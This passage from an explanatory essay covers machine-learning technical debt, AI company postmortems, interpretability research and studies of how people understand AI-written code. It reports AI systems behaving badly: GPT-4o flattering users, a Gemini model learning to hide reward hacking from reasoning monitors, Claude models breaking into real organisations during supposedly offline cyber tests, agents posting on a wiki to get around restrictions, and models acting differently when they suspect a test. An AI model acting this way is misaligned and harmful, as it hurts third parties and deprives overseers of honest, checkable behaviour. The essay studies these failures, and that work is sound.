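A year later, the storms change course, and rainfall at one site is no longer related to rainfall at the other. The old two-gauge model would still be exactly right. The new one still multiplies A by 4.6, although 3 would now be best, and its mean squared error is 6.56, about 50% of the total variance of 13.

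A change of units can have a similar effect. In the simplest kind of training, it would not: if gauge B's operator switches to metres and the engineers retrain, B's weight becomes 200 and A's stays at 3. But many systems penalise large weights, to keep the model from fitting accidental patterns in the data. Suppose training minimises this sum:

mean squared error + 0.1 × (weight on A² + weight on B²)

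| Training | Weight on A | Weight on B, per centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, both gauges | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| No penalty, gauge B closed | 4.60 | none |
| Penalty, both gauges in centimetres | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Penalty, gauge B in metres | 4.18 | 0.001 |

When the engineers changed gauge B's units to metres, its readings became a hundred times smaller. B would now need a very large weight to have much effect, and the penalty prevents that.

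"Everything" is an exaggeration. If the two gauges had been uncorrelated, closing B would have left A's weight at 3. But Sculley and colleagues applied the principle to learning settings, the selection of training data and almost any other adjustment, and in a large system nobody can list all the correlations in advance. They advised engineers to watch for changes in the model's predictions instead. One of their checks compares the average prediction with the average outcome. It would miss the river fault, because the forecasts are still right on average. To find it, an engineer would have to look separately at days when it rained only at A. Sculley and colleagues also recommended checking the data in slices to catch such faults.

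### Dependencies outside the code

A model can also become entangled with other systems. Suppose the river forecast runs 5 cm too high for a town downstream, and the town's engineers train a small model that subtracts 5 cm from it. When the original team fixes its error, the town's forecast becomes 5 cm too low. Such corrections can build on one another, forming what Sculley and colleagues call a correction cascade, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

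The original team may not know that the town uses its forecast. In that case, the town is an undeclared consumer, like the bank that relied on the order of the disability payments. Access controls help because other teams must ask before using a model's output.

A model's inputs can also change without its owners knowing. If a gauge has always read 10% low, the model has learned a weight that compensates, and repairing the gauge makes the model's forecasts too high. Engineers can keep using a frozen copy of an input until they have tested the new version, but the copy goes out of date. Inputs that a model barely needs are also a risk. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on products it still identified by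 those numbers.

Some programs depend on each other through their effects on the outside world. One program might choose which products a web page shows while another chooses the reviews. If engineers improve one, users click differently on both the products and the reviews, which changes the other program's data. The paper calls this a hidden feedback loop. It also describes two stock-market models at rival investment firms, where a bug in one affects how the other trades, much as firms' programs affected one another in the Flash Crash.

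A mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code. Sculley and colleagues gave examples of what these settings must account for, such as an input that the system recorded wrongly from September 14 to 17 and another that does not exist before October 7. An engineer who doesn't know about the September error will train the model on bad data without seeing an error message. They also wrote that a mature system built around a general-purpose package might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of the package. They offered this figure as an illustration and did not measure it.

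### How strong Google's evidence is

The blogger Adrian Colyer (2016), in *Machine Learning*, described the lessons of the 2014 paper as "hard-won experience at Google". Both papers offer experience. The longer one contains no experiment, no count of how often each problem occurred and no comparison with ordinary software, and it acknowledges that nobody has a strict measure of technical debt.

Later studies mostly agree with it. In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed and surveyed the company's engineers and reported that machine-learning components were harder to handle as separate modules than ordinary software components. In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google reported that 92% of the 53 AI practitioners they interviewed had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which flawed data caused trouble later in a project. In 2023, Aaditya Bhatia and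 colleagues compared 318 open-source machine-learning projects with 318 others. Comments in which programmers admitted to shortcuts were about twice as common in the median machine-learning project as in the median project without machine learning.

The interviews and surveys show that the problems are widespread, but they rely on the engineers' own diagnoses. The comparison of comments is more systematic, but its result may reflect machine-learning programmers being more candid, or more of their code having started as research. None of the three studies tested how well engineers understood their systems. The AI companies' reports are more informative about that, because they describe what the engineers expected and what happened instead.

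### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together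 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 2 points more than a flattering one, and two changes to the scoring each give flattering answers an extra 1.2 points. A team that tests each change separately will find the honest answer still ahead by 0.8 points and approve both. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points more than the honest one, and training begins to favour it.

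OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but it had no specific test for sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this was poor evidence because people may like a model for flattering them. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

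On Sunday, April 27, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI concluded from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night, it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The old version still worked, whereas Knight's engineers had made matters worse by restoring old code.

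OpenAI kept control of the model without first fully understanding the fault. On May 2, it still described its explanation as an "early assessment" in which the changes "may have played a part". It did know what behaviour it wanted, since its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it intended.

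OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. Sculley and colleagues had recommended limiting how many actions a system can take, such as marking messages as spam. Such a limit would not have helped here, because sycophancy does not make a chatbot send more messages.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

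Faults can also degrade a model's answers when the model has not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that ran its Claude models. These faults sometimes made Claude's answers noticeably worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own software.

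From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could handle much more text at once. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among its servers raised the proportion, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

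On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that used Google's chips. The setting sometimes made very unlikely words likely, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

A workaround had hidden the remaining fault since December 2024. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible token. To save time, some of Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the highest scores. Engineers had added the workaround because the most likely token sometimes went missing. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a fault in the approximate method, which could return completely wrong tokens. The fault came and went with unrelated details, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

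Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. Their early complaints looked like ordinary criticism, and because each fault had different symptoms on different servers, the reports seemed to contradict each other. The company's tests missed much of the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

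FAUN.dev lists the dates of the repairs. Anthropic reversed the faulty setting on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4, but the correction did not reach every cloud service until September 18. It removed the token fault from one model on September 4 and from another on September 12. That day, Anthropic added the second model to the list of affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), ten minutes before announcing there that it had identified the root causes. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting some loss of speed.

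The engineers did not have to explain the model's inner workings to make these repairs. They understood each part well enough to fix it, but for a month they did not know how the parts were interacting.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic made the models visibly worse, but in October 2026 Google described one that could have looked like an improvement. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. This means getting a high score by a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google meant to penalise such shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

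A model can avoid that penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, the use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and somebody relying on its written reasoning would have missed them.

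This is entanglement between distant parts of a pipeline. The setting that determined whether the scoring system could see the model's reasoning also made a safety check elsewhere less reliable. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model discussed shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google measured the effect afterwards, in a run where the penalty had acted throughout training. To fix the problem, it removed the reasoning from the scoring system's input. In a comparable run after that change, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. That comparison makes Google's account better evidence of cause than the other companies' accounts, though it rests on one small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google cited the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers had already demonstrated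 the danger in a deliberate experiment in 2025, so Google's mistake involved a known risk.

### Sealed tests that were connected to the internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model has to enter a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but in some exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither knew that the test machines were online.

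As a result, the models attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

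The earliest of these attacks happened in April 2026, but Anthropic did not find them until July 24. It looked only because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic had had the transcripts of its tests all along. The first two affected organisations it reached had not detected the attacks either.

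The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed runs included one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a break-in, and the break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes another misconfiguration in the January run. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it, but the abort command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, then explored its surroundings, found a real organisation's machine and used a password stored there to take control of it. A working abort command would have ended the run before the break-in,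 and a sealed network would have prevented the broken command from leading to harm outside the test.

Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents mainly operational failures because the models wrote that they believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In its September 9 assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it largely continued, stopping only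 when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers then searched the model's training for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Anthropic could still repair the test environments. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, and by September it had tightened security, added monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. It believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been offline as intended. That is plausible, but keeping a model offline works only when it does not need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions during it.

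When Anthropic tried its new monitoring on the old transcripts, a monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

### What it means that the companies found these faults

A defender of the AI companies could reply that they found these faults, explained them in public and fixed them. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. All large software companies have faults in their systems, and a company that investigates them is in a better position than one that does not. Anthropic's engineers explained even a fault that changed when they turned on their debugging tools. On this view, the difficulties Sculley and colleagues described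 do not make a training pipeline impossible to understand.

However, the companies' routine tests did not prevent any of these faults from doing damage, and several were found by luck or by other people. Users exposed the degraded Claude models and helped to expose the flattering ChatGPT. Anthropic learned that its tests were online after a competitor disclosed a different problem. OpenAI recognised its fault, which millions of people could see, three days after the release began. Anthropic took about seven months to recognise its January incident, which appeared only in internal records.

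The reports cannot show what proportion of faults the companies find, because nobody knows the total. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is good evidence that few serious break-ins remain undiscovered in those records, but it provides no evidence about other kinds of fault. Outsiders have found some faults that the companies had not disclosed. In September 2026, a group called Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki. The agents had used the site to share answers during a research task and to get around restrictions. Muncaster reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident and acknowledged that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour.

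The reports also don't show whether faults are becoming rarer, because a company that searches harder can report more faults even if it has fewer. After the trouble in 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems its customers use. In April 2026, it published another postmortem, about its coding agent, Claude Code, and users had again complained first. Fortune (2026) reported that one user told the company they appreciated the explanation but did not trust that it covered every issue.

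The repairs required different amounts of understanding. Engineers could correct a routing rule because people had written it and could read it, but they had no such rule to correct for Mythos 5's recklessness. Anthropic thinks changes to its training made later models behave better, and has some experimental support for this. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

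## 2020 to 2026: trained models that their developers cannot fully explain

When a payment program rejects negative amounts, a line of code makes it do so, and the person who wrote that line could once explain why. Mythos 5's developers wrote a training procedure, which set the weights that produce the model's answers, so no such line of code accounts for its recklessness.

In the first and largest stage of training, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 20%. Training calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that probability, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that raises the probability. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. In later stages, developers reward answers that people prefer or scoring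 systems rate highly, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up ratings.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Reading one every second would take about 5,500 years and reveal almost nothing about how the model works. In a simple spam filter, each weight corresponds to one word, so an engineer can see that "lottery" makes a message much more likely to be marked as spam. In GPT-3, what the model learned about Paris is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes.

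### What developers know and what they do not

Developers know a lot about their models. They chose the architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. They know what kinds of data they used and how the finished model scored on thousands of tests. They also have an exact copy of every weight, so they can repeat the arithmetic behind any answer.

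Developers can record all the arithmetic behind an answer, but for most answers they cannot identify which of the billions of multiplications mattered or what those multiplications represent. They also cannot determine how a model will respond to an untested input without running it. They cannot test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

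For a while, the disability agency could have phoned a former programmer who understood its system. An AI company would have no such person to ask even if all its staff stayed for 20 years, because nobody has ever had that understanding of its model. Good documentation can preserve what the company knows about how it trained the model, but researchers have to discover how the model works, much as the Fogbank engineers had to discover what the impurity did.

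Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses some words over others. He quoted his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training, but they do not choose the exact structure that results.

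AI models are unusual in that a company makes them from scratch, owns every part and still cannot explain what they do. But Amodei went too far in calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". In 1972 Weizenbaum was already describing military programs that nobody understood, and farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. In a footnote, Amodei himself lists economies and snowflakes among things people understand in principle but not in detail, and can sometimes control.

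Later statements are more hopeful about progress, but they do not claim that developers can now fully explain their models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* reported that Claude's internal activity had an orderly structure and was not a "chaotic jumble of numbers", but called the tool that revealed this imperfect. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers from universities and AI companies, stated that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

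### Tracing one answer through a model

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal computations. The obvious place to start is the model's neurons, small units that each output one number, but most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Two neurons, for example, can hold three concepts:

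| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Doubt | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 reads −0.5, a researcher has to look at neuron 2 to tell rhyme from doubt. If both are present, the readings add up to −1 and 0, which looks like the opposite of Texas. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, but Anthropic had found about 30 million in the medium-sized Claude 3 Sonnet.

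In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for following concepts through a calculation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe these steps:

1. Train a more readable stand-in for the model's neurons. It has to reproduce their combined output using "features", units that training discourages from being active at the same time.
2. Label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that responds to Houston, Austin and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".
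3. Run the stand-in on one prompt and correct it so that its output matches the original's exactly. The corrections go into the record as unexplained errors. The attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, come straight from the original.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. If "Texas" has an activity of 4 and its connection to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2.
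5. Remove the features that matter least. Removing nine tenths of them typically costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. The result is a map of the calculation, called an attribution graph.
6. Test the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether its answer changes as the map predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph showed both a memorised link from Dallas to Austin and a longer path that identified the state first. On the longer path, Dallas activated Texas, and Texas and "capital" together favoured Austin.

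When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers came close to fully understanding this one answer. They could explain it, predict what a change would do and make the change. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose the prompts, so the success rate on ordinary users' questions could be quite different.

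Without corrections for a particular prompt, the best stand-in for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model only 50% of the time, on a set of prompts that left out the easiest predictions. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, which researchers group and simplify by hand. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information the model moved from one word to another but not why. When Anthropic later released tools for running the method on models with public weights, its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) said only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

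### Turning internal activity into words

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce something closer to plain text. One, the natural language autoencoder, uses two extra copies of the model. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a few paragraphs of English, and the second is trained with it to reconstruct the activity from those paragraphs alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

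The method helped Anthropic find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The generated text suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to training data that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

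The generated text can also be false. When researchers applied the method to a rhyming couplet about a rabbit, it produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Training rewards text that helps the other copy reconstruct the activity, whether or not the text is true. Invented details about the prompt can be caught by rereading it, but invented motives are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. As a test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the generated text, converted the edited text back into activity and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

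Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder trial. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, then asked an AI auditor to find the motive. With the new tool, and without access to the training data that had planted the motive, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is a large improvement, but still far from Amodei's stated goal that interpretability would reliably detect most problems with models by 2027.

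The other method, called the J-lens, finds for each word in the model's vocabulary the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8. The pattern for "spider" appeared in its internal activity before it answered, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so four different calculations must have used the same pattern.

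These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When Anthropic removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. The J-lens therefore seems to show an important part of the calculation but leave most of it unexplained.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He reported the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The multilingual experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because Qwen is a weaker model or because his team made mistakes. He accepted Anthropic's main finding and expected the J-lens to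 be useful for suggesting possible causes of a model's strange behaviour. He did not expect it to flag everything important, and added that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

### Whether partial explanations are enough

In late 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a goal it described as "far out of reach". Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team now chooses a measurable task connected to safety and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning.

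The team's own disappointing results were part of the reason. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool for finding features. It predicted that classifiers built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. In a talk summarised in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda cited a case at Anthropic where a simple adjustment to a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

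Critics of this approach think it gives up on understanding too early. One researcher who replied to the team's post argued that Darwin could not have predicted the uses of evolutionary theory before he had the theory. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability by the same scores as methods that take less effort, the work that survives will be the work that raises those scores, even if it explains nothing.

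Which side is right depends partly on what an overseer needs. A partial explanation can be enough to find a fault, as it was with the Russian answers, because engineers can check the lead. It is much less useful for showing that a model has no faults. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who search a stand-in for signs of deception and find none. The researchers can conclude only that they found none in the stand-in, because the original may reach the same answers by a different route.

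Both sides often assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues call this "largely untested". An adjustment that suppresses some behaviour can stop working on new kinds of input without producing an error message. A published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests may also help an attacker get around the refusal.

According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing methods explain only parts of processes that are simpler than the models' high-level abilities. The gap in complexity between the Dallas example and a coding agent that works for hours on a stranger's files is much larger than the gap between the spam filter and the Dallas example.

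### Why written reasoning gives only a partial view

Many overseers rely instead on a model's written reasoning, which is real evidence because on the hardest tasks the model does much of its work in text that a person can read. A model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing its next token, so it does better on a hard problem if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back.

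A model can do easier steps without writing them down. Anthropic asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its internal activity, but it wrote only the sentence. Larger models can do more steps this way, which is one reason Nanda does not expect monitoring of written reasoning to work forever.

A model's account of its method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path that estimated the total and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its training data contains many explanations of addition by that method, and nothing in training had required its explanation to match its calculation.

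Training can widen the gap, as it did when Google accidentally penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. Tools that read internal activity could have the same weakness. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that if developers reward a model when its decoded internal activity looks harmless, the model may learn only to make the decoded version look harmless.

### Tests that the model recognises

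When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. System cards from 2026 describe models that show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Sometimes a model writes that a scenario looks staged. At other times, an interpretability tool detects signs of suspicion that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to estimate how often models recognize a test without saying so. The tool found signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. The figure was below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Nobody can check whether these figures are correct, but they fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote tests to be more realistic, as expected if the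 tool is measuring something real.

A developer who sees no harmful behaviour in 1,000 trials can usually conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Test awareness weakens this conclusion, which holds only if the model behaves the same way in trials as in real use.

According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests. In a separate experiment with the J-lens, they suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an executive. The model never resorted to blackmail before the suppression, but sometimes did afterwards.

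Neither experiment measures how the model behaves in real use. Nanda pointed out that suppressing the pattern for a word may simply stop the model from writing it, and what a model has written affects what it does next. But the experiments show that the perfect score was not good evidence of how the model would behave when it had no reason to suspect a test.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable behaviour

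Developers can predict one result of training very accurately, which might seem to show that they understand their models better than they admit. The result is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average this over a large body of text. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company trained much smaller models and fitted this curve to their results:

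loss = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*

*C* is the amount of computing used in training, *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that more computing cannot remove. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

That is impressive, and it is a kind of comprehension, because predicting under new conditions is part of the definition. But the curve predicts an average over a very large number of tokens, and a dangerous difference in behaviour can depend on very few of them. Suppose two models are identical except at one kind of decision, where the next token either keeps a user's files or deletes them. The safe model gives "delete" a probability of 0.1%, and the dangerous model gives it 99.9%. If "keep" is the correct token, the loss there is 0.001 for the safe model and 6.9 for the dangerous one. If this decision comes up once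 in a million tokens, the models' average losses differ by 0.0000069, which is too small to notice when a typical loss is about 2.

Specific skills fall somewhere between the average loss and a single rare decision. Around 2022, researchers reported that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, suppose an answer counts as correct only if all 20 of its tokens are right, and each token has the same independent chance of being right:

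| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

The model improves steadily at predicting tokens, but someone who looks only at complete answers sees an ability appear with little warning. A researcher who knew how the answers were scored could have predicted the rise. OpenAI did something similar when it used smaller models to predict GPT-4's score on part of a coding test.

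So developers can predict some skills, if they know in advance which skill to measure and smaller models already show a trend. But trends can reverse. On one task, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did better. Developers also have no trend to extrapolate for a behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

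The loss curve also describes only the first stage of training. Developers change a model's behaviour in later stages, often with different objectives. OpenAI could have predicted GPT-4o's loss very accurately and still released the update that led the model to flatter its users, because it made that change long after the first stage.

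## 2025 and 2026: experiments on whether people understand code that AI wrote for them

Language models write ordinary source code, so developers could study every line before using it, whereas nobody can see how a model works by reading its weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how well people understand code that AI has written for them. On average, people understood less when AI wrote the code, but the gap was sometimes small and depended heavily on how they used the AI.

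### Storey's three kinds of debt

After working with the students who had lost track of their own product, Storey proposed in March 2026 that a software project can have problems in its code, its people or its documents. Technical debt lies in the code. Cognitive debt, as she uses the term, is a team's loss of shared understanding. Intent debt is the lack of any record of what the system is for and why it works as it does.

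Suppose an online shop holds refunds above £200 for a day so staff can check for fraud. If programmers have copied that rule into five files, the shop has technical debt. If nobody on the team remembers why the delay exists, it has cognitive debt. If nobody wrote the reason down, it has intent debt. A coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and edits code on its own to meet a goal a person has set) might then remove the delay when somebody asks it to speed up refunds, and the new code could pass every test.

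Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt, because it makes it easy to tidy code and write tests, while the other two kinds of debt grow. Her argument builds on Naur's view that the main product of programming is what the programmers learn. Programmers who write code by hand, even messy code, have to work out what it should do, so they form at least a partial picture of the program. They can skip that work when they accept generated code. Storey acknowledges that developers have always copied code they did not fully understand, but she thinks the gap between the code and their understanding of it can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

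One reason people may not notice is "cognitive surrender", the researchers Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. A person who surrenders stops judging the work, unlike a writer who uses a spell-checker for one small job but still judges the text. Storey cites Shaw and Nave's finding that surrender raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong.

Willison (2026) recognised the problem in his own work after reading an earlier blog post by Storey. He had been asking AI for entire new features without reviewing the code. This worked "surprisingly well", but he got lost in his own projects. Each new feature became harder to reason about, and eventually he could no longer decide with confidence what to do next. This is one person's impression, though he is an experienced programmer. Willison worries about cases where the core of an application becomes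 a black box, but he does not think every program needs close study. If code only fetches records from a database and passes them on, a developer can try it, guess how it works and glance at the code to check.

### Searching for planted errors

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant programmed one task by hand, did another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked participants to find them. For the third task, participants searched a ready-made solution. Participants did not know about this test beforehand.

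| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

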